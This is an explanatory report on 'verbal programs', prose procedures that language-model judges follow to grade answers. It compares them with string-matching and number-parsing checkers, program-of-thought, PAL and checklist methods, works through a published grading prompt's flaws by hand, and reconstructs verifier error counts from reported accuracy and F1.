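# Verbal programs: language models that verify answers by following a written procedure, compared with code-based checkers

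## Verbal programs and the checkers they compete with

A verbal program is a procedure in ordinary prose for deciding whether an answer is correct. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives the procedure together with the answer and carries out the steps in order before giving a verdict. In a typical verbal program, the model first identifies the answer's type (a number, a short phrase, a multiple-choice letter, a full sentence) and then applies the comparison prescribed for that type. Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced the name in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (May 2026), for the method they used to grade answers while training a model to reason about images. The older alternatives are ordinary software that compares two strings or two numbers, and a language model asked directly whether the answer is right.

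### What a verifier is for

A verifier is anything that takes a task and a response and returns a verdict or score on whether the response is correct. Many verifiers also receive a gold answer, which is a reference answer accepted as correct. They then only have to decide whether the response is equivalent to the gold answer.

The most familiar use of a verifier is scoring benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is usually the share of its responses that the verifier accepts, so the verifier's errors directly affect the published score.

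A verifier can also choose among answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement, with one language model producing candidate solutions and another picking from them. In 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues sampled five attempts from Claude Opus 4.6 at each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the verifier, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 86.4%. In real use, the verifier normally has no gold answer to consult, because someone who already had the answer would not need to generate candidates.

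The third use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many responses, a verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, write the standard reward as

R(y, ŷ) = 1 if ŷ = y, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the gold answer and ŷ the model's response. They add that the method typically assumes a verifier in the form of a program, and they leave open-ended generation outside the scope of their own work because it lacks automatically verifiable correctness.

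The equals sign works for multiple-choice letters, but in free-form answers, similar spelling is a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. "9.5 million" and "9.5 billion" differ by one letter and by a factor of a thousand, while "9.5 million" and "9,500,000" are the same number. Sometimes comparing the strings is not enough. If the question asked for a figure in thousands, "9,500" is right. If the gold answer is rounded, "9,487,312" may be a better answer or a mistake, and a checker would need the question and its source to tell which.

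### One pair, four checks

Suppose a question has the gold answer "9.5 million", the response is "9,500,000", and nothing in the question makes the difference in notation matter.

- Exact string match compares the two character by character. They differ at the second character, so the verdict is "incorrect".
- A number parser, a few lines of code, deletes the commas, turns the word "million" into a multiplication by 1,000,000, and compares 9500000 with 9500000. The verdict is "correct", provided that the programmer thought of "million"; "nine and a half million" would need another rule.
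- A yes-or-no prompt hands both strings to a language model with a single question and no procedure. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the question is whether the prediction is semantically equivalent to the gold answer, and the model must output TRUE or FALSE; a current model will almost certainly output TRUE here, by whatever route it likes.
- A verbal program has the model write down that the gold answer is a number, then what the response gives as its final answer, then whether the two values match. The verdict is "correct", and the written steps leave a record of how the model reached it.

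The example favors the verbal program more than it appears to, because Wang and colleagues' prompt uses this same pair to illustrate equivalent numbers. A model that runs their program on it therefore has little left to work out. The pair shows how the four checks operate but is not evidence about which is best. It also appears in a looser prompt in the late-2026 revision of *UniDoc* (2025), a paper on question answering over long documents. That prompt has the model follow three ordered steps, in which it reconstructs a full reference sentence from the gold answer, states the sentence that the response implies, and compares the two under one rule for numbers and another for text. How much structure a judging prompt needs to count as a program is a matter of degree. As a working test, this report counts a prompt as a program if it prescribes ordered steps and branches.

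The first two checks are code-based checkers, verifiers that use ordinary software to compute the verdict, whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Exact match also belongs to the narrower class of rule-based verifiers, which apply fixed rules. The others in this class are keyword match and regular expressions (patterns that describe which strings to accept). A checklist is a set of separate yes-or-no questions about a response, such as "does it give a number?" and "is the unit right?", whose answers are combined into a score. A verbal program can contain such questions, but it also fixes their order and makes later steps depend on earlier results.

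### Program of thought and PAL

The term "verbal program" is easily confused with "program of thought", and Wenhu Chen is an author of both papers. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) started from the observation that language models often reason sensibly but get the arithmetic wrong. The prevailing method, chain-of-thought prompting, had a model write out its reasoning in prose and do the arithmetic along the way. Chen and colleagues point out that if each addition is correct nine times in ten, a chain of fifty additions is correct less than 1% of the time. In a program of thought, the model instead writes its reasoning as Python code, with meaningful variable names such as `interest_rate`, and a Python interpreter runs the code and returns the answer.

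PAL, short for program-aided language models, appeared in the same month. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) have the model alternate between prose and code, writing the prose as comments that the interpreter skips. For a puzzle about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, the model writes three lines of code, which set `tennis_balls` to 5, set `bought_balls` to 2 * 3, and add the two. The interpreter returns 11. The two methods differ only slightly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Chen and colleagues reported scores of 71.6% for program of thought and 72.0% for PAL, both with Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model of that period.

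Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment showing that the benefit comes largely from doing the arithmetic in code. They replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. They compared the prose reasoning for the original and large-number versions of 25 questions and found it nearly identical in 16, so in most of those cases the model planned the solution correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Stronger models narrow the gap on easy material. With GPT-4, Chen and colleagues report 92.0% for chain of thought and 97.2% for program of thought on GSM8K, but on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the figures were still 58.2% and 74.0%. The leading models of late 2026 are far beyond either Codex or GPT-4, so these numbers help explain the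 method more than they predict how current systems would perform.

In a program of thought, a model writes code to solve a problem, and an interpreter runs the code. In a verbal program, a model follows a procedure written in prose to check an existing answer. A program of thought is new for every question, and the interpreter runs it exactly as written, even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, another financial dataset, and attributed 47% to wrong values in the variables, 33% to wrong logic, and a further 15% to both. A universal verbal program stays the same for every question, so its author can debug it once. The uncertainty is instead in the execution, since a model may skip a step or perform it badly.

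The output of a program of thought also has to be checked, and Chen and colleagues used code to do this. On GSM8K they rounded the output and required an exact match. On FinQA they relaxed the comparison for chain-of-thought answers, whose arithmetic is imprecise, and accepted a relative difference of up to 0.001. For a gold answer of 9.5 million, that tolerance accepts any response within roughly 9,500, which is reasonable for a rounding error but too loose for an exact count. In the remaining 5% of the TAT-QA failures, Chen and colleagues believed the model's answer was correct and the error was in either the official scoring script or the gold answer.

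### The language of the procedure and the executor

Each of these methods involves two independent choices, which are what language the procedure is written in and what executes it. The procedure can be written in prose, code, or pseudocode, which has the layout of code (functions, conditions, loops) but leaves the wording free. The executor can be a language model or an interpreter. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes PAL and program of thought in these terms, as a reasoner that generates code joined to an interpreter that executes it.

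Comparing a prose procedure followed by a model with a Python program run by an interpreter changes both the language and the executor, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two with an intermediate case, in which a model writes a Python program and then works through it in its own output, without an interpreter. *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (2023) also has a model follow code-like instructions, replacing the usual prose description of a task with pseudocode.

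The opposite corner of the scheme pairs prose with an interpreter, but an interpreter cannot run free prose. The closest it can come is a controlled language. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) cites Attempto Controlled English, a 1996 system that restricted English to a less natural-sounding subset that software could parse.

| Language of the procedure | Executor: language model | Executor: interpreter |
|---|---|---|
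| Prose | Verbal program | Attempto Controlled English (restricted English only) |
| Pseudocode | Pseudo-code instructions | None; pseudocode that an interpreter accepts is code |
| Code | Code simulation, as in Tong and colleagues | Program of thought |

Most of the methods in the table solve problems or perform tasks. Only the verbal program is a verifier by definition, but the classification also works for other verifiers. A number parser belongs in the bottom right cell, next to program of thought. A yes-or-no prompt does not fit in any cell because it contains no procedure.

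### From Dijkstra's objection to the name

Dijkstra (1979) made the classic objection to programming in prose, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, several decades before language models made it practical. Dijkstra disputed the advocates' assumption that giving the machine more of the work would leave less for the human, arguing that communication between the two is also work and that a badly chosen boundary between them can increase the labour on both sides. Dijkstra considered formal notation a privilege because a formal text has to satisfy only a few simple rules, which exclude all sorts of nonsense that is hard to avoid in ordinary language. On this view, the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Dijkstra also valued error messages, since a programming language that rejects a silly mistake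 saves its user from a wrong result.

The essay ends with the suspicion that machines which take instructions in Dutch or English would be as hard to make as to use. Making them is no longer the obstacle, because language models now routinely follow prose instructions, but using them is still somewhat hard. For example, in Wang and colleagues' own prompt, the branch for full sentences, type D, ends with an instruction to write down a "Type C Score", although type C is multiple choice. If the label had been a variable name in Python, a later line that looked for the type D score would have stopped with an error. A model reading the prose will probably ignore the mistake, but whoever wrote the procedure gets no warning either way.

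For a long time the response to the objection was to restrict the language, as Attempto did, or to cut the task into smaller pieces. Jin credits Ballard and Biermann, in 1979, with the insight that finer procedural steps bring human intent closer to what a machine can execute. In 2023 researchers began giving models instructions that looked like code but had no interpreter to run them. *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* tested two families of open models, CodeGen and BLOOM, and found that they did better with pseudocode than with prose instructions. It also found that adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered performance for both kinds of instruction, and in many cases the models went on to invent further examples and never solved the task. Natural Program, a format for prose reasoning that a model can check one step at a time, appeared the same year. So did E&V, in which a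 model executes pseudocode to analyse software. In the later ProgCo, a model executes pseudocode to check its own answers. Jin's FASTRIC, from December 2025, returns to prose and is a way of writing prompts that makes the states and transitions of a conversation explicit.

By May 2026, the idea of a model executing a written procedure was familiar. Wang and colleagues gave the procedure a name and used it to grade free-form answers during training. They saw rigid rules as precise but brittle and simple prompts as flexible but erratic, and they distinguished their method from asking the judge to write Python. They use three names for the same method. It is "Structured Verbal Verification" in the body of the paper, "Universal Verbal Program" in the heading above the prompt in the appendix, and "VP" in the results.

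### How to measure a verifier

Measuring a verifier's accuracy requires a set of responses that people have already labelled right or wrong. If the verifier returns a score, the evaluator must also choose a cut-off above which a response counts as correct. The verifier can then err by accepting a wrong response, called a false acceptance, or by rejecting a right one, called a false rejection.

The examples in the table below come from one invented test. Of 100 responses, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The verifier accepts 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

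| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | "Correct" on a wrong response | Accepting "9.5 billion" for "9.5 million"; 10 cases |
| False rejection | "Incorrect" on a right response | Rejecting "9,500,000" for "9.5 million"; 6 cases |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (54 + 30) / 100 = 84% |
| Precision | Share of accepted responses that are right | 54 / 64 = 84.4% |
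| Recall | Share of right responses that the verifier accepts | 54 / 60 = 90% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 87.1% |
| Consistency | Share of items with the same verdict in every repeated run | Same verdict in all five runs on 90 of 100 items: 90% |

Which of these errors matters depends on how the verifier is used. On a benchmark, the two kinds partly cancel. The verifier in the example accepts 64 responses where 60 are right, so the model's score is off by only four points, although the verifier misjudged 16 responses. Those 16 errors still matter to anyone who wants to know which questions the model got wrong. Cancellation doesn't help when the verifier is used to select an answer, because a single false acceptance can put a wrong answer in front of the user. In training, the damage from false acceptances accumulates, because a model that happens to produce a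 kind of wrong answer the verifier accepts is rewarded for it and then produces more answers of that kind.

Precision also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the same verifier, which accepts 90% of right responses and 25% of wrong ones, checks 200 responses to hard questions, of which only 20 are right. It accepts 18 right responses and 45 wrong ones, so precision drops to 18 in 63, or about 29%. A precision figure from an easy test set can therefore greatly overstate precision on a hard one.

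F1 has its own flaw because it ignores correct rejections. On the original 100 responses, a verifier that accepts everything without checking has a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75%. That F1 might seem respectable, but the verifier's accuracy is 60%.

It would also score 100% on consistency, as would exact string match, which rejects "9,500,000" every time. Consistency measures whether a verdict is repeatable, not whether it is right. A language model's verdict on the same item can vary because the model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wang and colleagues ran each item five times at a temperature of 0.7 and counted it as consistent only if all five verdicts agreed. This is a strict standard. If a model gives the minority verdict on an item in one run out of twenty, and the runs are independent,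 the chance of five identical verdicts is only about 77%. More runs would lower the figure and a lower temperature would usually raise it, so two consistency figures are comparable only when the number of runs and the temperature match.

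## Writing the procedure

Wang and colleagues printed their whole program in an appendix. They used Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, an open, text-only language model, as the judge that carries out the program. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the response, and rates how close the response is in meaning to the gold answer.

### The four steps

In step 1, the judge classifies the gold answer as a number (type A), a phrase of up to about five words (type B), a multiple-choice option (type C), or a sentence or longer text (type D). It then writes a line such as "Ground Truth Type: A". The type depends only on the gold answer, so the judge should follow the same branch for every response to a given question.

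In step 2, the judge looks for an answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around its contents. Models often put their final answers to mathematical questions there, and Wang and colleagues told the model they were training to do so. The judge copies the contents of the box, or writes "None" if there is no box. This separates the final answer from the reasoning before it, which may mention several candidates.

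Step 3 branches on the type of answer. For a number or a short phrase, the judge writes down the response's answer, the gold answer and whether they match. A match scores 1.0 and anything else 0.0, and the judge deducts 0.1 if the box is missing. For multiple choice, the judge works out which option the response selected, compares it with the correct one, and looks up the score in a small table. For a sentence, the judge uses the question to rewrite the gold answer as a full sentence, writes the sentence that the response implies, discusses whether the two mean the same, and picks a score between 0 and 1.

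In step 4 the judge writes a short conclusion and puts the final score in a box of its own. It may use only one box, presumably so that ordinary software can find the score.

### What the written lines are for

A language model generates each piece of text based on the text so far, so once the judge has written "Ground Truth Type: A", it will probably make a numerical comparison next. The lines the judge writes also show a person who disagrees with a verdict whether the judge got the type wrong, copied the wrong string or made a bad comparison. Wang and colleagues expected the lines to make verdicts less variable, but they tested the program only as a whole, so their results can't show which lines matter.

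Some evidence suggests that writing a critique before the verdict can make a judge less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. Each judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, though it also made the judges more likely to say yes. The labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

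A line with three permitted values leaves a judge less room to reason its way to an error than a free critique does, so this result is only weak evidence against Wang and colleagues. It is still a reason for keeping the lines short and factual. The "detailed comparison" in the sentence branch is the line most like a free critique.

The program rewrites the gold answer for a different reason, which is to give the judge two complete statements to compare. Suppose the question is why a factory closed and the gold answer is "Its main customer moved production abroad." This sentence doesn't mention the factory or the closure, so the program adds them from the question. Oddly, it does this only for type D, where the gold answer is already a sentence. Shorter gold answers depend on the question even more, but they go to the phrase branch, which has no such step. The rule for unanswerable questions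 is also in the type D branch, although "Not answerable" has two words and would normally count as type B.

### A multiple-choice answer by hand

Suppose a question asks in which quarter sales peaked, with the options A (first), B (second), C (third) and D (fourth). The gold answer is B. The response ends with a boxed B followed by the words "second quarter". A judge that follows the program writes these lines:

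| Step | Line |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ground Truth Type: C |
| 2 | Boxed content found: B |
| 3.1 | Identified option letter: B |
| 3.1 | Match method: Direct letter |
| 3.2 | Ground truth option: B - second quarter |
| 3.2 | Model's answer: B |
| 3.2 | Comparison result: Correct letter |
| 3.3 | Type C Score: 0.7 - correct letter in box, correct text following |
| 4 | Conclusion: The response selects the correct option. |
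| 4 | `\boxed{0.7}` |

The response is correct but loses 0.3 because it adds two words, even though they are accurate. The letter alone, without a box, would have scored 0.9.

The judge might not give 0.7, because a boxed B also satisfies the first row of the score table, "correct letter in box", which is worth 1.0. In Python, a chain of conditions would stop at the first one that holds and return 1.0. The program has no rule for which row takes precedence, so a judge could justify either score and might give different scores in different runs. The written lines don't determine the score either, because the comparison result is "Correct letter" in both cases.

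The letters A to D label both the answer types and the answer options, which causes another problem. A judge given the gold answer B might write "Ground Truth Type: B" and follow the phrase branch. There, a response of B would match the gold answer and score 1.0, so the mistake would give a fairer result than choosing the correct type.

The line "Ground truth option" requires the full text of the correct option. The questions in this project are about images, and a text-only judge can't see options printed inside an image, so it would have to leave the line incomplete or invent the text.

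### A sentence answer by hand

Suppose the response to the factory question is "The plant shut because the company that bought most of its output shifted manufacturing to Vietnam", with no box.

| Step | Line |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ground Truth Type: D |
| 2 | Boxed content found: None |
| 3.1 | Reference answer sentence: The factory closed because its main customer moved production abroad. |
| 3.2 | Model's implied answer: The factory closed because its main customer moved production to Vietnam. |
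| 3.3 | Analysis: Both give the same cause. The response adds the country. |
| 3.4 | Type C Score: 0.9 |
| 4 | Conclusion: The response agrees with the reference and adds one detail. |
| 4 | `\boxed{0.9}` |

The rewriting works well here because, once both sentences have the same form, the only difference is between "abroad" and "to Vietnam". The wrong label in step 3.4 is the mistake in the published prompt. There is no penalty for the missing box, although the penalty would have been 0.1 in the branches for numbers and phrases.

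The choice of 0.9 is less certain. The program reserves 0.7 to 0.9 for "high similarity with minor differences" but doesn't specify where in that range an added country belongs. If the gold answer is that exports rose by 12% because of a weak currency, and the response says 21%, a judge could call this a minor difference (0.7 to 0.9), a partial overlap (0.4 to 0.6) or a contradiction (0.0). The judge is rating similarity, and a response with one wrong figure can be very similar to a right one.

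### From a score to a verdict

The table below shows how the program scores answers that are all correct.

| Form of the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Option letter in a box | 1.0 |
| Option letter without a box | 0.9 |
| Option letter in a box, followed by the option's text | 0.7 |
| Option's text in a box, no letter | 0.3 |
| Option's text, no letter and no box | 0.0 |
| Number or short phrase in a box | 1.0 |
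| Number or short phrase without a box | 0.9 |
| Sentence, with or without a box | Up to 1.0 |

Wang and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with human labels of "correct" and "incorrect", so they must have had a rule for converting scores into verdicts, but they do not state it in the paper or its appendices. A pass mark of 0.8 would reject the correct answer about sales. A pass mark of 0.5 would accept that answer, but it would also accept some sentences that only partly overlap with the gold answer, and it would still reject a correct option given as text in a box. No single pass mark works for every branch, because a correct option can score 0.3 while a half-right sentence scores 0.6.

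Mixing format and correctness is easier to defend in a training reward. Software has to find the model's answer, and a small bonus encourages the model to put it in a box. But a correct option in plain text scores 0.0, the same as a wrong answer. The training method treats an outcome reward of 0 as a failure and attributes it to the model's perception or reasoning, which makes no sense when the answer was right. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues show a successful response from their trained model, with the correct answer "AWS". As printed, it has no box, so their program would give it 0.9.

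Other judging prompts have the judge ignore format altogether. Under the prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), the judge must disregard boxes, punctuation, capital letters and stray formatting marks, and must not penalize a missing "Final answer:". The judge must also treat the gold answer as authoritative and not dispute it by solving the problem again. Wang and colleagues' program doesn't include this last instruction.

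The multiple-choice branch would be easy to repair. The judge could write the letter the response selects (looking it up if the response gives only the option's text), then the correct letter, and then "correct" if the two match or "incorrect" if they don't. A regular expression can check for the box, and code can add any format bonus afterwards.

### One program for every task, or one for each

A universal program needs debugging only once, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. Wang and colleagues' program has no branch for a list, a date or a figure in thousands, so the judge has to fit these into one of the four types.

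With a gold answer, the task is always to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and a universal program is usually good enough. Without one, the requirements differ from task to task and the procedure has to state them. The usual solution is to have a model write a checklist for each task, and its quality then matters a great deal. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, to follow instructions such as length limits and banned words. The reward was the share of checklist items that a judge marked as satisfied. The trained models scored as follows on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can check:

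| Source of the checklists | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B | Judge: GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B before training | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| True requirements stored with the data | 85.90% | 86.58% |

Training with a rule-based verifier raised the model's score from 73.89% to 87.20%. With the smaller judge, better checklists from DeepSeek-R1 added more than seven points. Switching to the larger judge with the same checklists added only 1.6 points.

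People can check generated items if there are few enough of them. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) had the model o4-mini write one to five criteria for each question in a benchmark about images. Seven annotators then rewrote unclear criteria and removed those without a basis in the question and the image. The finished benchmark had 653 questions. Dash and colleagues had 56,339 training prompts, too many for most teams to check this way.

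A generated procedure can include pseudocode or code. ProgCo generates pseudocode for each problem. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), a model writes a separate checker for each set of instructions. The model writes code for constraints that software can check, such as a word limit, and a yes-or-no prompt for those that depend on meaning.

### Prose or pseudocode

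Someone who knows the subject but does not program can write and correct the procedure in prose. Pseudocode forces the author to make decisions that are easy to overlook in prose. For example, Wang and colleagues' score table would have a definite order if it were written as a chain of `if` and `elif`, and types called NUMBER and CHOICE would not be confused with option letters.

The 2023 experiments that favored pseudocode are weak evidence for verification procedures, because they tested general tasks and used models far weaker than any a developer would now choose as a judge. An author can probably get most of pseudocode's benefit in prose by giving everything a distinct name and adding the instruction "use the first row that applies".

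### Branches or a checklist

A procedure with branches suits comparison with a gold answer because numbers and sentences need different comparison methods, and only one comparison is needed. But an error in step 1 can make every later step wrong.

A checklist suits a response that has to meet several requirements. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, checklist items should be clear, atomic (each tests one thing), measurable, and independent of the scores on other items. Independence rules out branches and prevents one mistaken answer from affecting the rest.

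Dash and colleagues calculate how much this independence reduces the variance of the score. The judge gives K answers, J₁, …, J_K, one per item, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the score is their average. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the score is at most 1/(4K), whereas the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4. With six items, the limit is 1/24. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that one judge's errors on the same response are probably correlated, which makes the reduction smaller.

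Averaging the items gives partial credit to wrong responses. Under a strict standard, a response that fails one of K requirements is wrong and should score 0, but a perfect judge that averages the items gives it (K − 1)/K, which is 0.67 for three items and 0.83 for six. Adding items therefore makes the score steadier but can also raise the score of a wrong response.

The alternative is to accept a response only if every item passes, but each added item is another chance to reject a correct response. GPT-OSS-20B accepted only 47.7% of the responses that satisfied IFEval's rules when it judged each response in a single verdict. When it judged one requirement at a time, it recognized 87.3% of the satisfied requirements. If errors are independent, a correct response has about a 67% chance (0.873³) of passing a three-item checklist. With six items the chance falls to about 44%, which is lower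 than with the single verdict. Most of the checklists that DeepSeek-R1 generated had between five and eight items.

The figure for whole responses is low partly because of the labels. IFEval's rules can check whether a response lists two books, but a judge may also object that the books are not really science fiction. In training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, checklists reached 84.20% on IFEval and single verdicts reached 80.80%. With GPT-OSS-120B, single verdicts did slightly better, at 85.58% against 85.00%. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than either judge, so a checklist may no longer improve accuracy much for simple requirements like these, but it would still show which requirement a response failed.

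### Generating and scoring the items

Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, brought the main published methods together in an open-source Python library. It has five kinds of generator:

- The direct generator gives a model the task, and sometimes a reference answer, and asks for yes-or-no questions.
- The contrastive generator compares good and bad responses to the same task and derives questions that tell them apart.
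- The inductive generator turns a collection of reviewers' comments into one checklist for a whole dataset.
- The deductive generator starts from quality dimensions defined by experts, such as coherence, and breaks them into questions.
- The interactive generator also starts from defined dimensions, and extracts criteria from sessions in which people and models think aloud while evaluating.

Optional refiners then merge duplicates, filter the items, test whether a model can enforce each one, and select a subset. The scorer puts the questions to a judge, either all in one call or one per call. The simplest score is the share of yes answers. If the items have importance weights wᵢ between 0 and 100, the score is

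Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where aᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A further option uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to its answers.

Dash and colleagues give the example of a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A good checklist checks that there are exactly three bullet points, that each is about Paris, and that the response avoids the banned word. A response that breaks only the ban scores 2/3 without weights, and 150/200, or 75%, with weights of 50, 100 and 50, even though it disobeyed an explicit instruction.

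Zhou and Tan tested the library on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as preferred. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 scored the responses. With the direct generator, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. This shows that the checklist scores reflect quality to some extent, but preference is not the same as correctness, and a verifier that scores the preferred response higher in only three pairs in four is not very precise.

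Many checklist failures begin with the items. Dash and colleagues told their generator that the answers should all be "yes" if and only if the response is correct, and they list four ways items go wrong. In the table, the coarse and spurious items are their examples, and the other two were made up for the same request.

| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too coarse | "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" | One answer covers two requirements, so the score can't show which one failed |
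| Too fine | Separate items for the first, second and third bullet point | The bullet points count three times and the banned word once |
| Spurious | "Is the response engaging?" | A correct but dull response loses credit |
| Missing | No item about "travel" | A response that uses the word gets full marks |

If an answer must pass every item in the procedure, a spurious item causes false rejections and a missing one causes false acceptances. More careful judging fixes neither problem, because the judge may answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

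### Binary or graded scores

A graded score carries more information, but judges get it exactly right less often. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on criteria with several ordered levels, though it was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Part of the gap exists because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more levels. A one-level error still matters if the pass mark lies between those two levels.

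The extra detail in ratings can make a verifier more useful as a source of training rewards even when it makes the verifier less accurate. A common kind of training algorithm learns from differences between the scores of several responses to the same question, so it learns nothing when all the scores are equal. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties and led to a better trained model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as judge. Yet that judge was less accurate with ratings in all four settings.

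Choi and colleagues had their judge, GPT-5-mini, mark each item as met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0). It had to support each mark with a line copied from the response and a short justification. Requiring a copied line is useful in any written procedure, because software can check whether the line occurs in the response.

A binary scale is the better default for judging correctness. It requires the writer to define what counts as correct, which Wang and colleagues' bands of similarity leave open, and nobody has to choose a pass mark afterwards.

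### One call or one per item

Asking about each item in a separate call keeps the answers from influencing one another. Zhang and colleagues found that putting all the items in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became more permissive throughout the list, especially in its early and middle parts. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

With newer models the difference is small, and neither arrangement is consistently better. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a single call with separate calls in September 2026, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human judgments. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed parity, defined as a difference reliably within five points, and seven were inconclusive. A single call was clearly better in two, both on essays by learners of English, by about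 six points, and separate calls were clearly better in the other two, by about five points each.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests as whole checklists but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because a judge writes something about every item either way. They also lose fewer verdicts when a request fails. DeepSeek lost nine verdicts from nine failed requests with separate calls, and 24 from five failed requests with whole checklists. For a checklist and a current model, it is reasonable to choose based on cost and convenience, but separate calls are safer with a small judge.

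A program with branches is harder to split into separate calls, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The calls have to run one after another, and ordinary software has to pass each result to the next call and choose the branch.

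## The direct test against a yes-or-no question

Wang and colleagues tested their program against a yes-or-no prompt and a set of rules on 273 pairs, each made up of a model's answer and a gold answer. The program and the yes-or-no prompt were given to the same judge, Qwen2.5-Instruct-14B, an open model from 2024, so only the instructions differed between them. The test was small, and the program's designers chose the pairs.

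### The 273 pairs

Wang and colleagues picked the pairs by hand from their training and test data, and human experts labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The paper names four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Label | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Correct | 61 |
| Rephrasing with the same meaning | Correct | 83 |
| Subtle error | Incorrect | 79 |
| Mixed facts | Incorrect | 50 |

The paper gives no examples of mixed-fact answers. Presumably they combine something true with something false.

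The rule-based verifier combined exact match, keyword match and regular expressions. The judge received either the four-step program or the one-line TRUE-or-FALSE question about semantic equivalence.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 67.0% | 58.7% | 100.0% |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 79.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Verbal program | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.3% |

The consistency figures come from five runs at a temperature of 0.7, and the rules score 100% automatically. No whole number of the 273 pairs gives the published 78.6%, since 214 pairs would be 78.4% and 215 would be 78.8%. Perhaps a couple of pairs were dropped because the judge gave no usable verdict. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

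In this set, 144 of the 273 answers are right, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have an accuracy of 52.7% and an F1 of 69.1%. The rules have a lower F1 than this verifier, although their accuracy is 14 points higher.

### Rebuilding the error counts

Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. The counts that follow are reconstructed from accuracy and F1, which is possible because the numbers of right and wrong answers are known.

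Let E be the total number of errors and A the number of right answers that the verifier accepts. Then

E = 273 × (1 − accuracy).

The usual definition of F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2A / (2A + E),

and solving for A gives

A = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)).

The number of false rejections is 144 − A, and the remaining errors are false acceptances.

For the yes-or-no prompt, an accuracy of 79.1% means 216 right verdicts and 57 errors. The formula gives A = 0.824 × 57 / 0.352, or about 133.4. A = 133 gives an F1 of 82.35%, which rounds to the published 82.4%, while A = 134 gives one that rounds to 82.5%. So the judge accepted 133 of the 144 right answers and rejected 11, and the other 46 errors were false acceptances. The same steps give one solution for the rules and two for the verbal program, where A = 139 and A = 140 both produce an F1 of 92.7%.

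| Verifier | Right answers accepted (of 144) | False rejections | Wrong answers rejected (of 129) | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 64 | 80 | 119 | 10 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 133 | 11 | 83 | 46 |
| Verbal program | 139 or 140 | 5 or 4 | 112 or 111 | 17 or 18 |

The calculation assumes one verdict per pair. The paper doesn't specify whether accuracy comes from a single run, a majority vote or an average over the five runs. If it is an average, the counts for the two prompts could shift by up to about three.

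The rules accepted 64 right answers. If these include all 61 exact matches, as they should, they accepted only three of the 83 rephrasings. This fits the paper's remark that the rules fail on rephrasings.

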